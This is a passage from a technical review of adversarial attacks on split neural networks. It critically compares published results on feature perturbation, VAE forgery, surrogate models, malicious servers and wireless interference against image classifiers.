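| ResNet152, 0.003 | 88.1 | 65.5 | 43.1 | 1.6 | 36.4 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| ResNet152, 0.006 | 96.9 | 90.5 | 76.7 | 3.4 | 63.3 | 31.0 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
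| ResNet152, 0.012 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 97.4 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 56.7 | 17.7 | 0.6 |
| ResNet152, 0.015 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 7.3 | 94.7 | 68.8 | 21.9 | 0.7 |

At the smallest budget, PGD's success falls steadily with depth, as the theory predicts. For ResNet152 at $\varepsilon = 0.012$, however, PGD succeeds 99.0% of the time against both the input and the first block, and almost as often against the third. The tie contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that the features are more robust than the input at every depth and attack strength.

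These rates are too close to 100% to rank the layers by. The budget at which the predictions for half the images change is more informative. For VGG16, it is about 0.003 after the first block and 0.006 after the third, so going two blocks deeper doubles the change the attacker needs.

Only the last block resists the attack across the whole range, and it does so much better in ResNet152 than in VGG16. ResNet152's low rates are probably not due to a weak attack. After the last block, that network has only an average over positions and one linear layer left, so the gradient barely misleads the attacker, as in the toy example, and PGD should come close to the best possible perturbation. But a split at that point leaves the server almost nothing to compute.

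The depth test changes the number of features along with the depth. In the standard VGG16, the third block outputs 200,704 values and the last block outputs 25,088. The last block might therefore be safer because it is deeper, because its output is smaller, or both.

The success rate also depends heavily on the choice of attack. On the third block of ResNet152 at $\varepsilon = 0.015$, PGD succeeds on 98.5% of the images and Square Attack on 21.9%. Testing with Square Attack alone would therefore make those features seem fairly robust.

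### Trained bottlenecks, JPEG and quantisation

Zhang and colleagues compared six ways of compressing the features. Three train a bottleneck. The first uses the ordinary classification loss, the second uses distillation (training the small network to imitate a larger one), and the third, BottleFit, uses both in stages. Two others keep the same number of features but store them in fewer bits, one with JPEG-style compression and the other by quantisation. The sixth, Entropic Student, trains a bottleneck by distillation, then quantises and encodes its output.

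These experiments used only Square Attack and Triangle Attack, at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. With the four trained bottlenecks, success on the input was on average 79.07% higher than on the features for Square Attack and 87.22% higher for Triangle Attack. With JPEG compression and quantisation, the gap was 55.8% for Square Attack and 0.25% for Triangle Attack, so Triangle Attack worked almost as well on those features as on the input.

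Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck layer provides the robustness and that the coding of the data matters little. The comparison suggests that storing features in fewer bits gives no protection against Triangle Attack. The evidence that bottlenecks provide robustness is much weaker, because both attacks belong to the group that had already done badly on ResNet152-fc. In a separate test, the white-box attack MIM succeeded on 79.5% of images against the 12-channel bottleneck of ResNet152-fc, at the smaller budget of 0.03. Although the compression test used a different base network, ResNet50, the MIM result makes it hard to interpret the low black-box success rates as robustness.

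### Gradient masking

Gradient-based attacks were left out because some of the compression methods can cause gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use this term for defences that leave the attacker without useful gradients. Misleading perturbations still exist under such defences, as they do with the VIB networks.

Quantisation is the simplest example of an operation without a usable derivative. A rounding function is flat between its steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, as *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) explains. PGD therefore computes a zero gradient and leaves the perturbation at its starting value. An attacker can avoid this by running the network forwards with the rounding and computing the gradient as if the rounding were not there. Athalye and colleagues extended this method to other such operations.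 Using it and two related techniques, they completely broke six of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, and partly broke a seventh.

Experiments on quantised networks show the same effect, though all of them perturbed the inputs rather than the features. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) traces the effect to rounding the activations (the values that pass between layers). Networks with only their weights quantised showed no apparent robustness. In *David and Goliath* (2024), perturbations crafted on a 32-bit network cut the accuracy of its 8-bit version to 29.90%, while direct attacks on the 8-bit version had failed to lower it that far. The paper also finds that inputs lie farther from the decision boundary in 8-bit networks, so some of the robustness gained from quantisation may be real.

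ZOO avoids computing gradients directly by estimating them from the network's outputs, but it often failed against the fully quantised networks in the 2019 study. If a test change is too small to cross a rounding step, the output stays the same and the estimated gradient is zero.

An attacker who perturbs the input of a BottleFit device has to compute a gradient through the rounding. An on-path attacker changes the integers after the rounding, so they only have to round their own perturbation to whole steps, which is much easier. A white-box test of the six methods was therefore possible, at least for attackers on the link.

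Athalye and colleagues list warning signs that an attack is failing for reasons other than robustness, such as black-box attacks beating white-box ones or a much larger budget bringing no more success. The depth results show neither sign, since PGD always does at least as well as Square Attack and its success on the features rises with every increase in $\varepsilon$. For compression, however, Zhang and colleagues raised the budget from 0.01 to 0.05 and found no distinct rise in success against bottleneck features. They took this to confirm that compressed features are robust to such attacks, but by Athalye and colleagues' criteria it is a reason to try a stronger attack.

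### Twelve channels and three

To test the effect of bottleneck size, Zhang and colleagues compared the original ResNet152 with two versions of ResNet152-fc, one sending 12 channels and the other 3. They used N-Attack and MIM under $l_\infty$, and Sign-OPT and PGD under $l_2$, at perturbation budgets of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. The 12-channel version had a clean accuracy of 77.47%, close to the original's 78.31%, and the attacks succeeded less often against it than against the original. Cutting the bottleneck to 3 channels lowered clean accuracy to 70.01% and in most cases made the network more vulnerable than the 12-channel version.

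The exception is MIM at $\varepsilon = 0.03$, which succeeded on 79.5% of images with 12 channels and 75.0% with 3. Zhang and colleagues discount this difference because success rates can vary by 2–3% between devices and random seeds. But the difference is 4.5 percentage points, about 2.4 standard errors with 1,000 images per network, so it may well be real.

The pattern fits the paper's claim that an intermediate width is best, but results at two widths are not enough to locate an optimum or to show that the lost accuracy caused the extra vulnerability. A network that classifies less accurately probably has smaller margins on many of the images it still gets right, and that alone would make those predictions easier to change.

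A larger tensor also helps the attacker under both norms. The $l_2$ budget is a mean per feature, so the total length of the perturbation can grow with the square root of the number of features, and four times as many channels allow a perturbation twice as long. An attacker limited by total power would not get this extra allowance, so going from the original network to 12 channels might protect less against them than these figures suggest.

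### Equal ε is not equal distortion

All the comparisons between layers and between networks assume that the same $\varepsilon$ means the same amount of interference. In the toy example, rescaling the features by 10 raised the required $\varepsilon$ tenfold without changing any prediction, and the same is possible in any split network. For a positive constant $c$, let the device send $c\,g(x)$ and let the server compute

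$$f'(h)=f(h/c).$$

In practice the server can absorb the division into the first weights of the tail. Every prediction stays the same, and so does the mutual information $I(Y;T)$, because multiplying by a constant is reversible. But an $l_\infty$ attacker now needs $c$ times the budget for the same effect:

$$\mathrm{ASR}'(\varepsilon)=\mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon/c).$$

Researchers who study why networks generalise know this argument well. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) showed that changing a trained network's parameters without changing its function can give its "flatness" almost any value. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) gives the version that multiplies one layer's weights by a factor and divides the next layer's by the same factor.

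Rescaling the features can reverse the order of the layers in the depth table. Suppose a device running the first block of VGG16 multiplies its output by 4 and the server divides by 4. At $\varepsilon = 0.012$, PGD's success after the first block would drop from 96.9% to the 50.3% measured at 0.003. Success after the third block, without rescaling, would still be 87.2%, so the earlier split would now look safer. But an attacker who can also multiply their perturbation by 4 would still succeed 96.9% of the time. (The paper does not state PGD's norm for this table. It is presumably $l_\infty$, but if the budgets are mean squares, multiplying the features by 2 has the same effect.)

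Features in a trained network need not have the same scale at every layer, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how large they are. If VGG16's third-block features are typically twice as large as its first-block features, the doubled budget required is the same size relative to the features. Comparing features with pixels has the same problem, because pixels lie between 0 and 1 and features may have a different scale. So the experiments cannot confirm the theorems, which assume equal loss of information, and they do not establish that features are generally harder to attack than inputs.

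Comparisons between attacks on the same layer of the same network remain valid, because rescaling the features affects every attack on that layer equally. PGD's large advantage over Square Attack therefore holds, as does the conclusion that knowing the tail helps an attacker. The result for the last block of ResNet152 is also fairly reliable. PGD flips 43.1% of images after the third block at a perturbation size of 0.003, but only 7.3% after the last block at 0.015. The last block's features would have to be more than five times as large as the third's to cancel its advantage. For VGG16, a factor between three and four would be enough. The bottleneck results are less certain, because each network learned its own feature scale in training.

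A better test would measure the perturbation relative to the size of the features, as $\|\delta\|_2/\|h\|_2$, or in quantisation steps. For each image and split point, a white-box attack would be used to find the smallest relative change that flips the prediction. The attack would need to be strong enough to succeed on every image when large perturbations are allowed. Researchers could then compare the median over images across split points. Random perturbations of the same relative size would show how much of the damage is due to the attacker's choice of direction.

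Measuring the perturbation relative to the length of $h$ does not remove the problem entirely. In the toy example, the shortest perturbation that flips the class is 26% of the length of $h$, and multiplying all the features by 10 leaves this figure unchanged. But multiplying only the first feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 lowers the figure to 8.7%, although every prediction stays the same. The measure has to reflect what limits a real attacker, such as transmission power or a check at the server.

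### Tests with budgets set for each layer

No one seems to have independently replicated the ImageNet depth test. Later work has mostly addressed other questions. *Resilience of Entropy Model in Distributed Neural Networks* (2024) examines interference with the component that compresses the features, and *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* uses a generative attack instead of one with a fixed perturbation budget. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* presents a strong recent attack on object detectors, but it perturbs the image rather than the features.

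An older experiment comes closer to a scale-normalised test. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, attacked the hidden layers of networks that had undergone adversarial training. They first perturbed the inputs and measured how far this moved the output of each layer, then set that layer's budget in proportion:

$$\varepsilon_i\ \propto\ \operatorname{mean}_x\,\|h_i(x)-h_i(x_{\text{adv}})\|_\infty .$$

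Each layer's perturbation budget scales with its features, so multiplying the features by 10 does not change the result. On all five image datasets, accuracy was lower when PGD attacked the hidden layers than when it attacked the input. Accuracy generally fell as the attacked layer got deeper, then partly recovered in the late layers.

This is nearly the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found, but the comparison calls for caution. These networks had been adversarially trained against perturbed inputs, which made the input unusually hard to attack. The budget also favours the feature attacker, who can reproduce any input attack whose shift in the features fits within the budget, and can also perturb the features in other ways. Kumari and colleagues therefore measured how much an attacker gains by attacking the link instead of the input, which is arguably more useful for deciding whether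 to protect the link than a comparison at equal $\varepsilon$.

Their method also suggests why late layers can look safe at a fixed $\varepsilon$. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of perturbing a vision transformer's input are subtle in the early layers and grow to their strongest in the middle and late layers. If the features move farther at each layer, a constant $\varepsilon$ allows a smaller and smaller fraction of the shift that an attacker could cause by perturbing the input.

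The most direct recent evidence on transformers comes from language models. In *The Blind Spots of Detection*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) split three large models across five machines and limited the perturbation relative to the norm of the activations. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell almost to zero at every split depth, while random changes of the same size did little harm at the one depth where they were tested. Because accuracy was so low throughout, the results cannot be used to rank the depths, but they give no sign that a late split protects the model.

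In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) perturbed the activations of the first few tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) and measured how many output tokens he could dictate. That number grew in proportion to the number of activation values he controlled. His models were not split between machines, but the result supports the idea that sending fewer features makes an attack harder, at least when the attacker wants one particular output.

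Fort also compared perturbing activations with replacing input tokens. In a model with 70 million parameters, an attacker could dictate one output token by replacing about eight input tokens or by perturbing about one twenty-fourth of a single token's activations. Measured in tokens, the activations were roughly 190 times easier to attack than the input, but the number of bits the attacker had to control was the same to within a factor of two.

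## Experiments with attackers who know only part of the model

PGD and MIM, two of the strongest attacks on the features so far, need the tail's parameters. In *AdVAR-DNN*, Yousefi, Mounesan and Debroy (2025) designed an attack for someone on the path between device and server who has no parameters, sends no queries and is not told the split point. Other researchers have studied attackers who hold the head, observe the features or run the server. These attackers change the features indirectly, by perturbing the input.

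### Forging features with a variational autoencoder

Yousefi and colleagues assume that the device and the server are honest and that the link between them is unencrypted. They leave open how the attacker gets onto the path. Once there, the attacker records passing tensors and trains a variational autoencoder (VAE) on them, a pair of networks that learn to compress data and rebuild it. For the 14 × 14 × 512 features of VGG19, the first network (the encoder) passes 100,352 values through a layer of 1,000 neurons and outputs a mean and a variance for each of 32 numbers. The VAE draws the 32 numbers from those distributions, which gives a short code $z$. The second network (the decoder, $D$) expands the code into a full tensor again. Apart from constant factors, training minimises

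$$\|h-D(z)\|_2^2+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid h)\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big),$$

where $q(z\mid h)$ is the distribution that the encoder assigns to the tensor $h$. The first term penalises poor copies. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as that distribution moves away from a standard normal one. It keeps all the codes in one region without large gaps, so a point between two codes usually decodes to a plausible tensor too.

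To attack, the attacker encodes the genuine tensor as $z_o$, takes the code $z_t$ of a tensor recorded earlier, mixes the two,

$$z_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,z_o+\alpha\, z_t,$$

and sends $D(z_\alpha)$ to the server. At $\alpha = 0$ the server receives the VAE's copy of the genuine features. At $\alpha = 1$ it receives a copy of the recorded ones, and nothing of the genuine tensor is left. The attack takes one pass through the VAE per tensor, so it adds little delay.

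Each VAE fits one layer of one network, and the operator may move the split point during use, so the attacker has to know which tensors come from the same layer and network. Yousefi and colleagues tried to group them by clustering, using tensors of the same size from VGG19 and MobileNet. The clusters had a silhouette score of 0.881, where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones. Clustering tensors from two layers of the same network scored 0.763 for VGG19 and 0.875 for MobileNet. But the silhouette score doesn't measure whether each cluster contains the tensors of a single network. One cluster in the VGG19–MobileNet test was much larger than the other, so if both networks contributed the same number of tensors, the clustering did not sort them by network.

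For the main experiment, Yousefi and colleagues fine-tuned three classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They recorded the features of 50,000 images at each split point and trained a separate VAE for each. The classifiers' accuracy was as follows:

| Network and layer | Feature values | No VAE | Copy only (α = 0) | Attack (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 3 | 139,968 | 77.97% | 13.0% | 3.0% |
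| AlexNet, 6 | 64,896 | 77.97% | 44.0% | 1.0% |
| AlexNet, 8 | 43,264 | 77.97% | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| AlexNet, 10 | 43,264 | 77.97% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| VGG19, 12 | 401,408 | 82.2% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| VGG19, 16 | 100,352 | 82.2% | 50.06% | 42.45% |
| VGG19, 18 | 100,352 | 82.2% | 67.0% | 0.0% |
| VGG19, 20 | 100,352 | 82.2% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| MobileNet, 20 | 401,408 | 69.4% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| MobileNet, 40 | 100,352 | 69.4% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
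| MobileNet, 50 | 100,352 | 69.4% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| MobileNet, 63 | 100,352 | 69.4% | 7.84% | 1.0% |

At layer 20 of VGG19, copying the features lowers accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, and replacing the code lowers it by the remaining 78. At layer 20 of MobileNet, copying alone lowers accuracy by 67.4 points, which leaves almost none for the attack to remove. AlexNet falls between the two, with copying at layer 6 lowering accuracy by 34 points and the attack lowering it by another 43.

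The MobileNet results mainly show that its VAEs reproduced the features poorly. Yousefi and colleagues suggest that the generated tensors do not match the features MobileNet has learned to use. The decoder may contribute, because its final sigmoid function limits values to between 0 and 1. Features can be larger, and the paper does not mention rescaling them. An attacker could get a similar result without a VAE by sending random numbers, since predictions unrelated to the image are right about 1% of the time.

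Yousefi and colleagues define the attack success rate as the percentage by which accuracy falls from its value at $\alpha = 0$. This separates the effect of the interpolation from that of the copying, but it can leave out most of the loss in accuracy. At layer 20 of MobileNet, accuracy falls from 2% to 1%, so the success rate is 50% even though the server is wrong 99% of the time. Relative to the accuracy of the undisturbed network, the fall is 98.6%. The paper also reports success rates above 90% at every MobileNet layer once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.6, which is inconsistent with its definition and the accuracies in the table.

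The 42.45% accuracy reported for layer 16 of VGG19 at $\alpha = 1$ is strange. The server then receives only a copy of another image's features, so it can be right only when its label for that image happens to match the genuine image's class. With 100 equally common classes and a randomly chosen target, this should happen 1% of the time. Either the targets shared the genuine image's class far more often than chance, the procedure was different for this layer, or the figure is wrong. The paper does not explain the result, which is therefore poor evidence that the layer is robust.

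### Replay as a comparison

An attacker who has recorded thousands of tensors can send one of them again. On CIFAR-100, replaying a randomly chosen tensor from the same split point would give an accuracy of 1%, for any network and any split point. The VAE lowers accuracy to about the same level at $\alpha = 1$, but it needs training and replay does not. Replay would also have worked against MobileNet, because the server would receive features that MobileNet had produced. *AdVAR-DNN* does not compare the VAE with replay, so its results do not show that the VAE adds anything at full strength.

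Yousefi and colleagues also want the server to be confident in its wrong answers, because they assume that low confidence could trigger an alarm. At layer 20 of VGG19, the average confidence at $\alpha = 1$ was 0.988, and 2,000 recorded tensors gave most of the benefit. A replayed tensor would get the same confidence as the first time, and the attacker could choose one from a clear image. Yousefi and colleagues did not try a detector, so the claim that the operator is unlikely to detect the attack rests on the confidence values they measured.

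The VAE might be more useful at intermediate values of $\alpha$. For layers 18 and 20 of VGG19, the success rate is close to 100% at $\alpha = 0.6$, where the forged tensor still contains part of the genuine code. This could matter if the server compares successive video frames or rejects exact copies of earlier tensors. Testing this would require measuring how far $D(z_\alpha)$ is from $h$ and whether a recorded tensor of another class is already as close. The paper doesn't report these distances, and the attack has no perturbation budget.

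### Why the studies disagree about split depth

Yousefi and colleagues conclude that deeper layers are more vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for perturbations of limited size.

The accuracies at $\alpha = 1$ give little support to either view. AlexNet's accuracy is 3% or less at every layer and MobileNet's is 1% or less, as one would expect when the attacker replaces the whole tensor. The accuracy at $\alpha = 0$, which Yousefi and colleagues use as the baseline for the success rate, changes with depth. For AlexNet, a fall from 13% to 3% at layer 3 counts as a success rate of 77%, and a fall from 41% to zero at layer 10 counts as 100%. Measured from the accuracy of the undisturbed network, the falls are 96% and 100%.

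The results for VGG19 suggest that deep features are easier to copy. This is partly because there are fewer of them, as layer 12 outputs four times as many values as the later layers tested. But accuracy on the copies still rises from 50% to 67% to 78% across layers 16, 18 and 20, which all output 100,352 values. Deep layers have already discarded much of the detail that does not help identify the class, so a code of 32 numbers can probably hold a larger share of the information the tail uses. Errors in the copy also pass through fewer remaining layers. The pattern is less clear in the other networks, where accuracy on the copies peaks at layer 6 of AlexNet and layer 50 of MobileNet.

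A layer's features can be easy to forge even when changing the server's prediction requires a large perturbation. Suppose the device sends a single feature, which is about +10 for cats and −10 for dogs, and the server checks its sign. An attacker who can change the feature by at most 1 cannot make the server classify a cat as a dog. An attacker with no such limit who has recorded the feature for one dog can send −10 instead. Moving the clusters farther apart would protect against larger bounded perturbations but not against forgery. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a perturbation of a given size succeeds when the attacker knows the tail, whereas Yousefi and colleagues measured how well an attacker who does not know the tail can produce plausible features, however far they are from the originals.

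### One perturbation computed from the head

*Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning* (Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who has extracted the head from a device. The attacker knows the head's parameters but nothing about the tail, cannot see the predictions, and does not have the full list of classes. They compute a universal perturbation in advance, a single pattern that they add to every image, so they don't need to search for one during use.

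The attacker starts with about 50 images of one class, such as the tench (a fish), and a larger set of other images. The experiments used 1,000 of these. They run both sets through the head and train a small classifier at each of several layers to tell the tench images from the rest. If $h_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$ and $c_l$ is that layer's classifier, the attacker searches for a pattern $\delta$ that makes all the classifiers answer "tench" for images of anything else:

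$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\left(\delta+\gamma\,\mathrm{sign}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\frac{\nabla_\delta\, c_l(h_l(x+\delta))}{\|\nabla_\delta\, c_l(h_l(x+\delta))\|_2}\right).$$

This is PGD with two changes. The sum over $x$ makes one pattern work for many images, and dividing each gradient by its length keeps any one layer from dominating. The step size $\gamma$ was 2/255. The attack uses the classifiers in place of the tail, on the assumption that features they classify as a tench will also disturb the layers on the server.

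Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues tested the method on four ImageNet classifiers, with the split a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the convolution layers, or after all of them. With tench as the target and $\varepsilon = 10/255$ under $l_\infty$, accuracy on 5,000 images was as follows:

| Split depth | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 33.13% | 12.25% |
| 2/4 | 28.96% | 15.29% |
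| 3/4 | 29.68% | 14.33% |
| 4/4 | 22.42% | 10.25% |

Both networks classify more than 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly without an attack, so an attacker who knows only the first quarter of the network can cause a large loss of accuracy. Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues compared the partial-knowledge attack with standard universal perturbations, which they computed with full knowledge of the network. On MobileNetV2 and VGG16, the attack based on only the earliest layers worked about as well as the standard perturbations. On ResNet50 and the larger Wide-ResNet101, the partial-knowledge attack did worse at shallow splits and generally improved as the head grew.

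The target class also matters, as patterns aimed at "warthog" or "crab" transferred less well than others. An attacker who cannot see the predictions cannot directly find out which class works best, so results for a favourable class such as "tench" may overstate what such an attacker would achieve in practice.

Combining several layers and normalising their gradients usually strengthened the attack. For MobileNetV2 split at three quarters, accuracy under attack was 30.23% with neither technique and 14.33% with both. For ResNet50 split halfway, however, normalisation alone worked better, lowering accuracy to 23.42%, compared with 28.96% with both.

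Making the server return the chosen class is much harder. Only patterns computed with access to the last layers did this with any regularity. Patterns from shallow heads pushed many images into the same wrong class, but usually not the one the attacker aimed for. The features moved towards the target class in the early layers, but the layers unknown to the attacker then moved them away from it. An attacker who knows only the head can therefore cause errors but has little control over which ones. In the 2026 journal version, Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues add a form of the attack with no target class and compare their method with white-box and black-box alternatives.

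### Surrogates trained on intercepted features

Zhang and colleagues left surrogate models out of their experiments because they expected attackers to need too many. Rossolini, Brau and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning*, show that the features make a surrogate much easier to train. Their attacker knows neither the head nor the tail, but can read the tensors sent between them and use these to build a surrogate of the whole network.

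The attacker's first obstacle is that the device sends each tensor as a list of numbers without its dimensions. The attacker collects several hundred lists and calculates how strongly each pair of positions varies together. Neighbouring values in a row of a feature map tend to rise and fall together, which produces a repeating pattern whose period gives the width of the map. If the original images are square, the map's height is normally the same as its width, and dividing the length of the list by the map's area gives the number of channels. In the BottleFit example, an attacker who found a width of 28 in a list of 9,408 values would infer 9,408 / (28 × 28) = 12 channels. With 512 tensors, the method found the right width in every case that Rossolini, Brau and colleagues tried. Small batches gave noisier patterns.

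The attacker then takes an ordinary network, in these experiments VGG16, chooses a layer at which to split it, and adds small layers that convert its features to the intercepted shape. Write $\hat g$ for the surrogate's head. Training minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\|\hat g(x)-g(x)\|_2^2+\tfrac12\,L_{\text{out}}(x).$$

The first term pulls the surrogate's features towards the real ones, which is called feature distillation. The second trains the surrogate's predictions to match the server's scores, or the server's labels if the attacker sees only those. If neither is visible, the attacker uses the true labels. Finally, the attacker uses the surrogate to compute perturbed images and submits them to the real system.

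This training requires the image behind every intercepted tensor, because the surrogate has to process the same image. Someone who only listens to other people's traffic doesn't have those images, although they could try to reconstruct them, as Ren and colleagues did. Rossolini, Brau and colleagues describe an attacker for whom this is easier, a customer of a company that offers a split model as a service. The customer can submit their own images, read the resulting features, and later use the surrogate against other customers.

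The experiments used CIFAR-10, with half of the test set (5,000 images) for training the surrogate and the other half for testing the attacks. In one test, PGD perturbations with an $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255 fooled the target on 96% of images when the surrogate was trained using the features, and on 61% when it was trained without them. Across the tests at this budget, using the features raised the success rate by 27 to 51 percentage points.

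The features also helped attackers who could query the server during the attack. GFCS, a score-based attack, takes its search directions from the surrogate's gradients and checks each step against the scores the server returns. With at most 100 queries and an $l_2$ budget of 0.5, using the features raised its success rate against ResNet56 from 43.5% to 84.8%. The rates reported for ResNet56 are consistent with a test on only 92 images, so a difference of a few points between surrogates could be sampling error, but this increase is far too large for that.

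Intercepted features were more useful than the server's scores for training the surrogate. At an $l_2$ budget of 1.0, GFCS succeeded against ResNet56 on 95.7% of images when the surrogate was trained on features and true labels, and on 69.6% when it was trained on scores without features. Hiding the scores would therefore do little to stop an attacker who can read the features from building a good surrogate, although GFCS would still need scores when it queries the server.

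Rossolini, Brau and colleagues also split both target and surrogate after the first, second or third block, using SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The success rates of PGD at 8/255 were as follows:

| Target | No features | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 62% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| VGG16 | 69% | 86% | 90% | 94% |
| MobileNetV2 | 74% | 73% | 85% | 88% |

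Features from later blocks usually produced a better surrogate, probably because matching them forces the surrogate to reproduce more of the target's processing. The high rates for VGG16 are partly due to the surrogate having the same architecture. For MobileNetV2, features from the first block did not help.

In practice, the attacker does not know how deep the split is and has to guess which layer of the surrogate to match. On CIFAR-10, moderate mismatches weakened the attack only slightly, but matching a deep split to a very early layer made it less effective than ignoring the features. Surrogates that were more accurate on unperturbed images tended to produce perturbations that transferred better. An attacker can therefore train several surrogates on the same intercepted data and keep the most accurate one.

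Rossolini, Brau and colleagues perturbed only images. The surrogate's later layers accept tensors of the same shape as the genuine features, so an on-path attacker could run PGD on those layers to perturb an intercepted tensor without touching the image. It is unknown how well feature perturbations would transfer from such a surrogate, and this matters more for attacks on the link than any of the results above.

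### An untrusted server that trains a shadow of the head

The attacker can also be the server. In *On the Robustness of Split Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied this in split learning, where several clients and a server train a network together. In the U-shaped version, the clients keep the data, the labels, and the first and last layers, and the server holds the layers in between. The clients send features forward, and the server sends gradients back to them. For ResNet18, the clients held the first two layers and the last one, and the server held the other fifteen.

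After training, the server sends its layers to the clients, and each client runs the complete network. No client sends features to the server during use, so a later attack has to come through the input. The experiment shows how much a dishonest server can learn about a head it cannot see, which is also relevant to an operator who trains a network this way and then uses it in split form.

The attack, SPADV (also written SLADV), takes place partly during training. While the clients train on their images $x$, the server trains its own "shadow" head $\hat g$ on other images $x'$, trying to reduce

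$$L_{\text{sim}}=\|\hat g(x')-g(x)\|_2 .$$

The server also adds the gradient of this loss, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the gradient it returns to the clients. The clients' head and the shadow then move towards each other. The clients see only the combined gradient and cannot easily tell that the server has altered it.

The server has no copy of the last layers, so it cannot aim at a wrong class. Instead, it joins the shadow head to its own layers and searches for a change to the image that lowers the cosine similarity between those layers' original and new outputs. Fan and colleagues took a single step of size 0.3 with a budget of 0.3. This cannot work as described, because they start from a perturbation of zero. The two outputs are then identical and their similarity is at its maximum, so the gradient is zero and the step does not change the image. Their program must have differed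 from the description, perhaps by starting from a little random noise.

Fan and colleagues tested the attacks on a network that classified CIFAR-10 images. With 2,048 images from the same dataset, SPADV lowered the network's accuracy by 31.65 percentage points. Two existing methods, VR and SSA, trained a complete surrogate on an equally large labelled set and lowered accuracy by 22.48 and 24.60 points. Fan and colleagues ran both with the settings recommended in the original papers, so the comparison favours SPADV if those settings included a smaller budget.

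The server's images need not closely resemble the clients'. With 4,096 images, the drop was 35.22 points using CIFAR-100 and 27.84 using the digits of SVHN, compared with 29.86 using CIFAR-10 itself. With only 128 images from CIFAR-100, the drop was still 20.31 points.

Much of the effect came from altering the gradients. With $\lambda = 0$, when the server only observed the features and trained its shadow model, accuracy under attack fell by 12.58 points. With $\lambda = 1$, it fell by 29.86 points. Altering the gradients also lowered the network's accuracy without any attack, from 81.25% at $\lambda = 0$ to 78.12% at $\lambda = 1$ and 75.67% at $\lambda = 100$. A client with a reliable estimate of the expected accuracy might notice the larger drop, but the smaller one could be mistaken for ordinary variation between training runs.

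These drops are modest for such a large budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.3 allows changes of about 76 brightness steps out of 255. That is nearly ten times the 8/255 budget with which PGD fooled the target on 96% of images in tests by Rossolini, Brau and colleagues. The datasets overlap, but the networks and measures of success differ, so the comparison is only rough. Still, it suggests that paired images and features are far more useful to an attacker than features from unknown images, even when the attacker can interfere with training.

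SPADV became weaker as the clients kept more layers. With a shadow model of fixed size, the drop in accuracy shrank from 29.86 to 15.89 points over four increasing head sizes. Enlarging the shadow model to match the largest head raised the drop only to 18.56 points. A larger head generally helps an attacker who has stolen the device, since it contains more of the network. An operator choosing where to split the model therefore has to weigh the risk of a stolen device against that of a dishonest server, which knows less of the model when the split is later.

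## Evidence from wireless links and other systems that transmit features

Most attackers with partial knowledge of the model perturbed images, and the one who altered features on the link forged whole tensors. More evidence on small changes to the features comes from three related fields: wireless systems that send features directly as radio symbols, cars that share features with each other, and vertical federated learning, where several clients send features to one server. None of these settings is exactly the same as split computing between one device and one server, and the differences can favour either the attacker or the defender.

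### Adding a signal over the air

Most split systems use a digital link. The radio protects the bits with an error-correcting code and a checksum, so the server normally receives either the exact bits or nothing. An attacker who only transmits interference can make packets fail, but can hardly change a chosen feature by a chosen amount.

In semantic communication, also called task-oriented communication, a neural network often produces the radio symbols itself. Each symbol carries two real numbers, and the receiver's network works on the noisy symbols as they arrive. Anything an attacker transmits at the same moment therefore adds to the features:

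$$r = a_s h + a_a\delta + n .$$

Here $r$ is the received signal and $n$ is the receiver's noise. The complex numbers $a_s$ and $a_a$ describe how the paths from the device and from the attacker weaken and rotate a signal. Split computing could also use an analogue link like this. *Adversary-Aware Private Inference over Wireless Channels* (2025), a privacy study, models one device that sends features to one server in this way.

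Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2022), in *Is Semantic Communications Secure?*, simulated attacks on a system for handwritten digits. The encoder turns an MNIST image into 40 transmitted values, a decoder rebuilds the image, and a classifier reads the digit. The attacker knows the decoder and classifier, computes an FGSM perturbation through both, and adds it to the received signal. The budget is the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), the power of the perturbation relative to the receiver's noise. Together with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), it gives the relative length of the perturbation at the receiver. With both ratios in decibels,

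$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|h\|_2}=10^{(\mathrm{PNR}-\mathrm{SNR})/20}.$$

The experiments used an SNR of 5 dB, so a perturbation as strong as the noise (0 dB) is 56% as long as the signal, and one at −10 dB is 18% as long. This measure does not change when the device rescales all its features, so it avoids one of the problems with a fixed $\varepsilon$.

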